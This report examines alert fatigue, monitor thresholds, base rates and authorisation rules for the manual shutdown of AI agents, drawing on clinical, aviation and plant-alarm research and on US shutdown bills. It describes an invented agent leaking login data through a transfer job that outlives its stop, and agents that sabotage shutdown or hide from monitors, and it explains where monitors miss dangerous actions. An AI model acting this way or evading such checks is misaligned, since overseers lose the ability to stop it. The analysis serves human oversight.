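# Alert fatigue and authorisation rules in the manual shutdown of AI systems

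## From alert to stopped system

A manual shutdown happens when a person orders an AI system to stop, usually after software has reported that the system may be acting dangerously. Many AI systems now run as agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, writing code, calling other software and sending messages. Nobody can read all of this activity as it happens, so companies use monitors, software that watches the agent and sends alerts, which are messages asking a person to look or act. An operator is a person with the authority to answer alerts and to stop the system or ask for a stop.

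Most alerts are false alarms. After enough false or unimportant alerts, people give them less attention, respond late or stop responding, which researchers call alert fatigue. The harm this does depends partly on the authorisation rule, which states who, and how many people, must agree before a stop or restart takes effect. If one tired person can halt a service that thousands of firms depend on, some halts will be mistakes. Requiring three people to agree may let a real emergency continue at four in the morning while someone tries to reach the third. There is little direct evidence on AI shutdowns. Most research on such decisions comes from hospitals, aviation, process plants, public warnings and trading, and it applies only partly to AI.

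### The stages of a stop

Suppose a company has assigned an agent to move its customer records to a new storage provider overnight. The case and its times are invented.

| Time | Stage | What happens | How the stage can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Activity | The agent starts copying customers' login details to a server outside the company. | The harm is complete before any alert goes out. |
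| 02:12 | Monitor and alert | The monitor matches the transfer to a suspicious pattern and sends an alert to the operator's phone. | The monitor has no pattern for this activity, or no access to the logs that would reveal it. |
| 02:19 | Acknowledgement | The operator wakes and presses "acknowledge". | Nobody answers, or the operator presses the button and goes back to sleep. |
| 02:34 | Diagnosis | She has read the agent's log and cannot rule out theft. | She takes theft for routine work, or routine work for theft. |
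| 02:46 | Authorisation | A manager, whose agreement the company's rule requires, picks up on the third call and agrees. | The manager never picks up, or agrees without looking. |
| 02:47 | Stop command | The operator ends the agent's process. | She lacks the access rights, or stops the wrong agent. |
| 03:15 | Confirmation | She finds the copying still going on at a cloud company, where the agent had started a transfer job, and cancels the job. | Nobody checks. |

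The time to stop runs from the first alert until the activity stops. Here it is 63 minutes: 7 for the operator to wake and answer, 15 for diagnosis, 12 to reach the manager, 1 to give the command, and 28 in which both of them thought the incident was over. A faster stop button would have saved at most a minute. The measure excludes activity before the alert, so a monitor that reads the logs only once an hour could allow most of an hour of extra copying without changing the time to stop.

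Diagnosis takes time because the evidence is ambiguous. An agent told to move customer records to a new provider will properly send sensitive data to an unfamiliar server, which can look like a leak. To tell a legitimate transfer from a leak, the operator has to find out who owns the server, and the agent's log may not contain that information.

An acknowledgement records only that a person has received the alert, not what that person concluded. In much on-call software, it also stops calls to the next person on the list. If an operator acknowledges an alert while half asleep, the software will not call her colleagues, and the company's records will show that somebody answered.

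Many organisations have never tried their stop command. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (ITPro) cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, published in July 2026 by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. The company sells data-security products, so it has an interest in a high figure, and the survey covers firms that use AI agents, which may be worse prepared than the companies that build the models. Even so, an operator should not assume that a command will work just because it appears in a written procedure.

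### Actions already sent

The last 28 minutes of the invented case result from an ordinary property of networked software. Ending a process stops it from issuing new instructions but does not affect those that other systems have already accepted, because those systems hold their own copies and carry them out on their own machines. The cloud company had received a valid request to transfer a set of files, and its computers could complete the transfer whether or not the sender was still running.

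The same holds for a payment order that a bank has accepted, an email that has left the outbox, a task on another machine's schedule, or a second agent that the first one started. An operator can cancel some of these through the receiving system, but can only try to repair the effects of others afterwards. Revoking the agent's passwords and access keys blocks further requests in its name, but a job that has its own access, or already has the data, continues. Stopping halfway can also lose data. If the agent had deleted customer records from the old store before writing them to the new one, an abrupt stop would leave them in neither.

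To confirm a shutdown, the operator must check each recipient of the agent's output as well as seeing the process disappear from a list. The operator therefore needs a record of everything the agent sent out. If the only record is in the agent's working memory, the stop command may destroy it, which is a good reason to keep logs somewhere else.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to maintain the means to shut down their systems. A company that received a government order to stop would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (the automatic record of what it did), and notify users as far as practicable. It would have a separate duty to confirm that it had carried out the order. Government officials would then verify that it had done so by audit, telemetry,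 on-site inspection or other forensic review.

### False shutdowns and missed emergencies

An operator can make two kinds of error. In a false shutdown, she orders a stop when there is no emergency, and in a missed emergency, nobody orders a stop during a real one. When real and false alerts look partly alike, ordering stops more readily reduces missed emergencies but increases false shutdowns.

In another invented example, an operator receives 200 alerts in a year, of which 10 come from real emergencies, and she grades the evidence behind each as weak, moderate or strong. Of the 10 real alerts, 6 look strong, 3 moderate and 1 weak. Of the 190 false ones, 8 look strong, 32 moderate and 150 weak. If she stops the system only on strong evidence, she causes 8 false shutdowns and misses 4 emergencies. If she also stops on moderate evidence, she causes 40 false shutdowns and misses 1 emergency.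 To miss none, she must stop on every alert, which causes 190 false shutdowns. Her skill and her monitor are the same under all three policies, which differ only in how strong the evidence must be before she stops the system.

Where that point should lie depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *F* the cost of a false shutdown and *M* the cost of a missed emergency. Assume for simplicity that a stop in a real emergency prevents all the harm and costs nothing in itself. Stopping then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *pM*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

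*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed emergency does 99 times as much harm as a false shutdown, the operator should shut the system down as soon as the probability of an emergency passes 1 per cent, even though most of her shutdowns will then be unnecessary. This is uncomfortable for her and her employer.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. A monitor that reported the owner of the outside server along with the transfer would strengthen the evidence from moderate to strong in some real emergencies and weaken it from moderate to weak in some false alerts. But if the operator has to gather the evidence herself, the harm in a real emergency continues while she does so. An emergency does not count as missed if someone orders a stop after all the data has gone, but the customers are no better off, so error counts should be reported with the time taken to stop the system.

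### How much to stop

The loss *F* varies greatly with the scope of the stop. A pause is a reversible stop of limited scope, such as stopping one session (a single user's conversation or run), one agent, or one evaluation (a test of what a model can or will do). A full shutdown stops a whole model, service or computing cluster (the group of machines on which models run). Pausing the agent in the invented case would delay one company's data move until the morning. Stopping the model behind it would cut off every customer who uses that model, and stopping the cluster would also halt whatever else runs there, possibly including the monitor.

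Suppose a missed emergency would cost \$1 million. By the threshold formula, if a needless pause of one agent costs \$1,000 in delayed work, pausing is worthwhile once the probability of a real emergency exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If a needless shutdown of the whole model costs its users \$500,000, the threshold rises to one in three. This comparison overstates the case for pausing, because it assumes that stopping one agent would end the danger. If several agents are acting together, or the fault lies in the model itself, most of the harm may continue after a pause.

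Security executives who spoke to ITPro objected to full shutdown for different reasons. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that business operations built on a model could break down overnight if it vanished, and that a shutdown switch could do economic harm if somebody triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point doubted that anyone could shut AI down completely, since it runs on phones, laptops, physical networks and data centres, and "you'd have to find all of it" first. Her objection applies most to models whose copies have spread to other people's machines. A developer that runs a model only on servers it controls knows where to send the shutdown command, but still has to deal with actions the model has already sent.

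The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring a graduated scheme that matches the measure to the severity and immediacy of the risk. The milder measures include slowing the model's output, reducing its share of computing power, disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk that a measure disrupts critical infrastructure.

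### Who may order a stop

Several American bills deal with shutdown, but none had become law by early October 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links many of them to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal government order an AI system stopped and would require companies to keep the means to stop it. U.S. House of Representatives records show that the bill was introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, lists new cosponsors up to 5 October and no roll-call vote. The bill covers AI systems whose computing power would cost more than \$100 million at market prices, and companies with at least \$500 million in yearly revenue from such systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop,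 acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but the bill gives neither a veto.

Before giving an order the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term takes in:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or \$100 million in economic damage;
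- concealment of the system's capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

All of these must happen outside structured testing, so it is unclear how the bill would treat an evaluation whose agents reach systems beyond the test.

The bill does not specify who inside the company must agree to a stop or how many people must authorise it. It sets deadlines for nearly everything around the order (15 days to report an incident, 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, 60 days to go to court), but no maximum time for the stop itself. The company need only confirm the stop "as soon as practicable". Refusing an order could cost the company up to \$20 million a day, which gives it a reason to act quickly.

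The bill is stricter about restarting. A company's request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and if the Secretary has not ruled on it within five days, the request counts as refused. This is a default on timeout, an outcome that takes effect automatically when nobody decides by a deadline, and here it keeps the system off. Under these rules, Congress would accept some risk of stopping a system late, because an incident must come first, and some risk of prolonging a false shutdown.

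The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would allow earlier intervention. According to WLRN, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development when the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". An official with that power can act before any damage occurs, but will also more often stop development that would have caused none.

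Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and make the developer, rather than the federal government, responsible for using it, according to A News in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the request by objecting. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September, which ITPro treats as a separate measure. Neither outlet reports a required number of authorisers or a time limit in either bill.

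Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. The EU has postponed the date from which this requirement applies. The article does not specify how many people must make the decision to stop the system or how quickly it must halt. The two-person check in Article 14(5) applies to acting on a biometric identification, so a single overseer may still press the stop button.

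## Why most alerts are false when emergencies are rare

In the example of the operator with 200 alerts a year, 1 alert in 20 came from a real emergency. At a large AI service, the share is likely to be far lower, even with a good monitor. That share depends on the monitor's error rates and on the base rate, which is how often real emergencies occur in the monitored activity. When almost every session is ordinary, even a very small error rate produces many more false alerts than there are emergencies.

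### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a hypothetical AI service runs 100,000 sessions a day and has one real emergency a year, a base rate of 1 in 36.5 million sessions. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary sessions. It therefore raises 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year, and an average of 0.9 real alerts a year, so about 1 alert in 40,000 is real.

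The general form is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its sign has appeared. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of emergencies that raise an alert) and *f* the false alert rate (the share of ordinary sessions that raise one). Then the share of alerts that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The numerator is the fraction of all sessions that are emergencies and raise an alert. The denominator adds the ordinary sessions that also raise one. The rule is easier to use with odds, because an alert multiplies the odds of an emergency by *d*/*f*. Before the alert, the odds for any session are 1 to 36.5 million. This monitor's alert is strong evidence of an emergency, since it multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.001, or 900. But that only brings them to about 1 to 40,000, so the alert is still almost certainly false.

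For half of the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 40 million ordinary sessions. The company would struggle even to verify a rate that low. If it tested the monitor on 100,000 ordinary sessions and saw no false alerts, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 3 in 100,000, which still allows three false alerts a day.

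Overall accuracy does not help in choosing a monitor, because one that never raised an alert would classify 99.999997 per cent of sessions correctly and miss every emergency.

The problem gets worse if the service grows but emergencies do not become more frequent. If the service expands to a million sessions a day and still has one emergency a year, the same monitor raises 1,000 false alerts a day, and only about 1 in 400,000 alerts is real. More sessions may also bring more emergencies, and if both grow at the same rate, the share of real alerts stays constant.

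A company can raise the base rate by monitoring only the activity in which emergencies are more likely. Hospitals face this choice with cardiac telemetry, the continuous monitoring of a patient's heart rhythm. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients admitted with chest pain. Their monitors raised an average of 4.7 alarms an hour and led to a change in treatment for 0.2 per cent of the patients. Suppose that a tenth of the invented service's sessions can reach outside systems, and that nine in ten emergencies occur in those sessions. Monitoring only those sessions would cut false alerts to 10 a day and raise the share of alerts that are real to about 1 in 4,500. It would also leave the service with no alert for the one in ten emergencies that occur in the other sessions.

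The calculation also depends on what the company counts as an emergency. An agent that deletes the wrong test file has not caused an emergency, but its owner may still want the alert. If such minor faults are common, many false alerts will have some use, and the operator will need a way to pass them on to owners without treating each as a possible shutdown.

### The threshold trade-off

Most monitors score how suspicious each session looks and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise, models these scores as two overlapping distributions, one for ordinary sessions and one for emergencies. Because they overlap, raising the threshold removes some real alerts along with the false ones, as happened when the operator with 200 alerts demanded stronger evidence.

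The invented monitor gives ordinary sessions an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and emergencies an average of 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.55. Both sets of scores follow bell curves. A threshold of 3.1 gives the error rates above. Raising it to about 4.3 gives a stricter monitor that catches 70 per cent of emergencies and wrongly flags 0.001 per cent of ordinary sessions.

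| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 90% | 70% |
| False alerts a day | 100 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 1 in 40,000 | about 1 in 520 |
| Review time at 10 minutes an alert | nearly 17 hours a day | 10 minutes a day |
| Emergencies with no alert in ten years | 1 | 3 |

Seventeen hours of review fills more than two eight-hour shifts. Over ten years the looser threshold catches two more emergencies, but it also produces about 361,000 more false alerts and adds 60,000 hours of reading. Whether catching one more emergency justifies 30,000 hours of reading depends on how much harm an emergency does. The comparison overstates the benefit of the looser threshold because it assumes that reviewers always recognise a real alert, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see.

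A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false alert rate at every threshold. The curve runs from the point where the monitor flags nothing to the point where it flags everything and so catches every emergency. A monitor that flagged sessions at random would lie on the straight line between these points. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along the curve, while better evidence raises the curve, so that the monitor catches more emergencies at the same false alert rate.

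Bell curves simplify the arithmetic, but they are unreliable at the extremes. A false alert rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on the most unusual harmless sessions, which may be far more common than a bell curve predicts. A new customer with odd but harmless work could suddenly double the number of false alerts.

### The same problem in computer security

Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the calculation to software that watches a computer network for attackers. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that recorded a million log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten entries, so 20 of the million entries came from attacks.

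With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 per cent of alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70 per cent only reduces that share to 58 per cent. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the limit on such a system's performance is its ability to suppress false alarms rather than to recognise attacks.

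He then compared the false alarm rate he required, 1 in 100,000, with the published tests of the time, using the most favourable figure when a test gave a range. Several systems had rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Systems that flag anything unusual did worst. Those that match activity against known attacks came closer, but the best-known test of them used simulated traffic, and their detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new.

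Axelsson had no measured base rate, and he found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He relied instead on studies of process plants, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system by the time half of its alarms were false. The detectors he reviewed are long out of date, but the calculation does not depend on them. He grouped his site's log entries into 100,000 events a day, the same volume that the invented AI service handles. He assumed two intrusions a day, while the AI service has one emergency a year, so its base rate is 730 times lower.

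A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring the signals, which makes the system useless. Waiting for more evidence can make an alert more reliable. If a second, independent signal from the same session also multiplied the odds by 900, about 1 in 46 such pairs would be real. But signals from one session are seldom independent, and an attack continues while the operator waits.

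### How many alerts one person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have long had more alerts, which they call alarms, than their operators could answer. The usual limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists both sets of targets. When the plant is running steadily, each operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes; about two is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor. After an upset, it should produce no more than ten in any ten minutes. A higher rate is called a "flood", and a plant should spend less than 1 per cent of its time in one.

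The stated reason for the steady target is that an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, the suggested targets rest largely on what companies on the drafting committees had found workable. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) traces EEMUA 191 largely to a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It also shows how another of the guide's targets, for a score of alarm usefulness, lost its caveats. The original report called the score's weightings "fairly arbitrary". The guide's first edition omitted that warning, and its third edition also dropped a note that the target was only an empirical value. The steady and upset targets above also come from the third edition; the current edition is the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

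Simulator tests suggest that the upset target is about right, or somewhat cautious. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports two studies by Louisiana State University. Students running a simulated pipeline responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, and more slowly at 20. Professional operators worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a backlog began to form. They had no other duties, so the tests show an upper limit on what operators can handle. A journal article, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), also found that pipeline operators' performance changed at 20 alarms in ten minutes, and recommended no more than one a minute.

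Plants often exceed these limits. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) collected monthly records from 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and the average across all consoles was 2.3. None stayed within the upset target, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were over-represented, but also complained that the targets don't account for a plant's size, complexity or level of automation.

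An AI company that adopted the steady target would allow each console 144 alerts a day. The invented service, with 100 a day, would pass, although only 1 in 40,000 of its alerts is real. The target works in a plant because of a further rule. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* includes among its principles that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response. A well-chosen plant alarm usually goes off because something has gone wrong, such as a tank filling too fast. Limiting the alert rate protects the operator's time but does not ensure that the alerts are worth believing, so an AI company would also need to track the share that are real.

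### Reducing alerts without only raising the threshold

Grouping helps when one fault sets off many alerts. Slaugenhaupt's *From managing to optimizing alarms* describes a compressor that supplies air to equipment around a plant. When its motor fails, an alarm reports the loss of air, and then a dozen or more devices raise alarms because they have no air. Once the operator knows about the compressor, the control system can suppress the later alarms. Similarly, if one faulty instruction causes 40 agents to send files to the same unfamiliar server, an AI monitor could show a single alert with a list of the agents.

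A separate fault can go unnoticed in the group. If a valve jams during the compressor failure, its alarm looks like another result of the missing air. One of the 40 agents may be sending customers' passwords while the others send harmless logs. Slaugenhaupt warns that rules for suppressing alarms during an upset can be more complex in some respects than a safety function, because they may affect hundreds of alarms and need the right sensors to recognise the situation.

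Removing duplicates can eliminate a lot of work. Lehet, Lopez and colleagues cite a study in which two patients caused 54 per cent of the alarms on a hospital's heart monitors in 24 hours, and 91 per cent of those alarms were for a low heart rate. Process plants call such sources "bad actors" and deal with them first. They also let an operator "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a limited time. But repetition can be evidence. A second failed attempt to open a password store may be a retry after an error, while a fiftieth suggests that the agent is searching for a way in. A merged alert should therefore show how many times the event has occurred and when it last did, and should return to the top of the list if the pattern changes.

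Waiting briefly before raising an alert prevents many duplicates and alerts about passing disturbances. *An investigation of sound levels on intensive care units* cites a 2009 study which found that only 23 per cent of intensive-care alarms were effective, and that a 19-second delay would remove 67 per cent of the ignored and ineffective ones. Although 19 seconds is a short delay for most patients, it may be too long when monitoring an AI agent, which can delete a database in less time.

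Ranking alerts by severity changes which ones the operator reads first, but not how many there are. The process-industry guidance recommends giving about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. A ranking is useless if nearly every alarm is at the top. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, most of the 2,040 alarms at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, appeared as high priority before the 1994 explosion, though many were purely informative, and operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

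Displays that sort alarms by priority seem to help. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), a master's thesis, found that sorting alarms into categories significantly reduced the time people took to acknowledge and answer them. In the Louisiana State tests, students gained most from such a display at 20 alarms in ten minutes, and professionals gained less. Both groups kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones, which is sensible as long as the ranking is right. If a theft begins with a small file transfer that the monitor ranks low, the alert may go unanswered until the theft is over.

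A likelihood display would show the operator how probable a real emergency is, instead of making every alert look the same. On the bell curves used earlier, a session that scores just above the looser threshold has about a 1 in a million chance of being an emergency. A session that scores 6 has about an even chance, and more than a quarter of emergencies score at least that high. An operator who saw these figures could check the second session first.

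The probabilities shown with alerts would look more exact than they are. With one emergency a year, the company would need decades of records to check whether alerts marked "50 per cent" were real half of the time, and by then the models and their work would have changed. A new kind of emergency could receive a very low probability because nothing like it appeared in the data behind the estimate, and the operator would then have a reason to ignore it. The screen should also show likelihood and severity separately, since the decision to stop depends on both.

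A second automated check examines what the first has flagged and discards the cases that look harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system of this kind, which reviews the actions of its coding agent and blocks dangerous ones before they run. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a yes or no. If it flags an action, a second stage examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning.

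Adding the second stage reduced the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent in 10,000 real actions the agent took for Anthropic's employees. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent in 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded what its user wanted, and from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17 per cent is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The tests were also of an automatic block on single actions, most of them much less serious than an emergency that would justify a shutdown.

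Some increase in misses is almost unavoidable with this design, because the second stage checks only the actions that the first has stopped. It can release a dangerous action by mistake, but it cannot catch one that the first stage let through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. Both stages also run on the same model and use the same record, so any evidence missing from that record is unavailable to both.

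If a second check with the same pass rates followed the looser monitor in the invented service, operators would see 4.7 false alerts a day instead of 100. Together the two would catch 80 per cent of emergencies, and about 1 alert in 2,100 would be real. On the bell curves, raising the first monitor's threshold until it also produced 4.7 false alerts a day would do almost as well, catching about 78 per cent of emergencies. A second check is worth adding when it uses evidence that the first lacked, such as who owns the receiving server.

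### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Boston Medical Center ran a six-week pilot on one unit that monitored patients' hearts. After physicians judged the change safe, staff slightly widened the limits at which the monitors sounded. They also eliminated alarms that reset themselves when the reading returned to normal. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports that audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Three-quarters of the reduction came from alarms for slow, fast and out-of-range heart rates, which fell from 62,793 to 3,970.

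The hospital found no adverse events related to missed cardiac events, and its Code Blue calls (emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing has stopped) fell by half. *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, adds that nurses remarked on the quiet and said they could spend more time caring for patients. The hospital extended the method to nine other units. The pilot compared one unit with its own past, so the fall in Code Blue calls may have had other causes, including chance. Much of the pilot's success also came from moving a threshold. Physicians know from long experience when a heart rate is dangerously slow, but AI companies have no comparable knowledge of which scores are safe to ignore.

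A smaller reduction may change little for the staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) studied one intensive care unit before and after it changed its heart monitors' default settings and trained its nurses. The targeted alarms fell by 24 per cent, but the nurses' alarm fatigue and attitudes to alarms did not improve. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) covered nine intensive-care studies and found that alarm reduction programmes mostly lowered the alarm burden. Few of the studies checked what happened to patients, so the review warns against reading them as evidence of improved safety.

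For an AI service, checking for harm would be harder still. The invented service's stricter threshold misses one more emergency every five years than the looser one. A six-week trial like Boston's would have about a 2 per cent chance of including such an emergency, so it would probably find no harm even if the change was unsafe. The company would have to test the stricter threshold on staged or simulated emergencies and hope that real ones resembled them.

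## Why operators miss or ignore frequent alerts

An operator who does not answer an alert may have failed to notice it, or may have noticed it and judged it false. Logs usually record both cases as an alert with no response, but they need different remedies. A louder tone can wake an operator who slept through the first one, but it will not persuade an operator who heard the tone and concluded from the last 300 alerts that this one could wait.

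Judging an alert false without checking it is often reasonable. An operator of the invented AI service who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 39,999 times in 40,000. Suppose each alert takes her ten minutes to read, and that time costs the company \$15. Reading every alert then pays only if each emergency she finds saves more than about \$600,000. A large theft of customer data could cost more than that, so the company may want every alert read. The operator may not want to read them all, because she loses sleep and gets none of the savings.

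*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which used records from American control centres and towers, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft may come too close, and if the controller has already told one of them to turn, no further action is needed. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in centres handling cruising aircraft and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it may count some wrongly ignored alerts as nuisances.

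Nurses also choose which alarms to answer first. According to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), monitors on a general children's ward can sound up to 152 times per patient per day, and as few as 1 per cent of the alarms matter clinically. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that nurses reached patients in about 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm, and in 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They also reached patients about twice as fast if those patients had already needed treatment after an alarm. A slow average response time can therefore include quick responses to the alarms that matter most.

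Five mechanisms make operators less likely to respond properly to alerts. False alerts lower their trust in a monitor, and some people match their response rate to the proportion of alerts they expect to be real. In both cases, they notice the alert but may not act on it. Attention also fades during a long watch, and people searching for something rare tend to stop too soon and may miss it. When many alerts arrive together, an operator may overlook a real one or dismiss it in haste.

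### Lower trust after false alerts

False alerts make people doubt later ones, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) studied this in a laboratory by varying the positive predictive value of a warning, which is the share of warnings that are real. People responded more slowly when that share was lower.

In the best-known field study, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly indicated the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that definition, 87.1 per cent of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99.0 per cent on the ward were non-actionable.

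The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They sorted these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
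|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, every response time rose with the number of earlier alarms. On the ward, the median barely changed, and only the slowest responses got slower. The category with the most earlier alarms contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. A patient whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may also keep the nurse busier in other ways, and the sample was too small for the researchers to separate this effect from alarm fatigue.

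The 2017 study was a larger attempt to do so, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. After adjusting for other factors, Bonafide and colleagues found no association between a nurse's response time and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. They suggested that exposure over months or years might matter more. That is possible, but a study within one ward can hardly test it, because every nurse on such a ward has had that exposure.

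Other evidence suggests that people can keep answering the alerts they consider serious. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. Response times rose by one second for every extra 128 alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, and for every extra 4.8 an hour for low-severity ones. Staff can confirm an alarm just by silencing it, so the figures don't show whether anyone examined the patient.

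The strongest evidence against the view that false alerts breed distrust comes from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and judged 47 per cent of the alerts false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not ignore more real alerts or answer them later, and their aircraft did not lose the required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert went off.

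Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. The controllers also had advantages that an AI operator would lack. More than half of their alerts were real, and they were already watching the same aircraft on their own screens, so the alert was a second check. An operator asleep at home learns of an emergency only if she trusts the alert enough to get up.

Asking staff whether they are tired of alerts may not reveal that they have stopped trusting them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study published in February 2026, one clinician reported no fatigue from a hospital's electronic alerts because staff did not rely on them. A company that only surveyed its operators could mistake this indifference for a sign that its alert system was working well. It would learn more by timing their responses to unannounced test alerts.

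To restore trust, the company has to raise the share of alerts that are real and show operators that it has. Telling operators how each alert turned out would help them learn which kinds of alert are reliable. If one detector is right half the time and another almost never, giving both detectors the same ringtone will make operators respond worse to both.

### Compliance, reliance and a monitor's two errors

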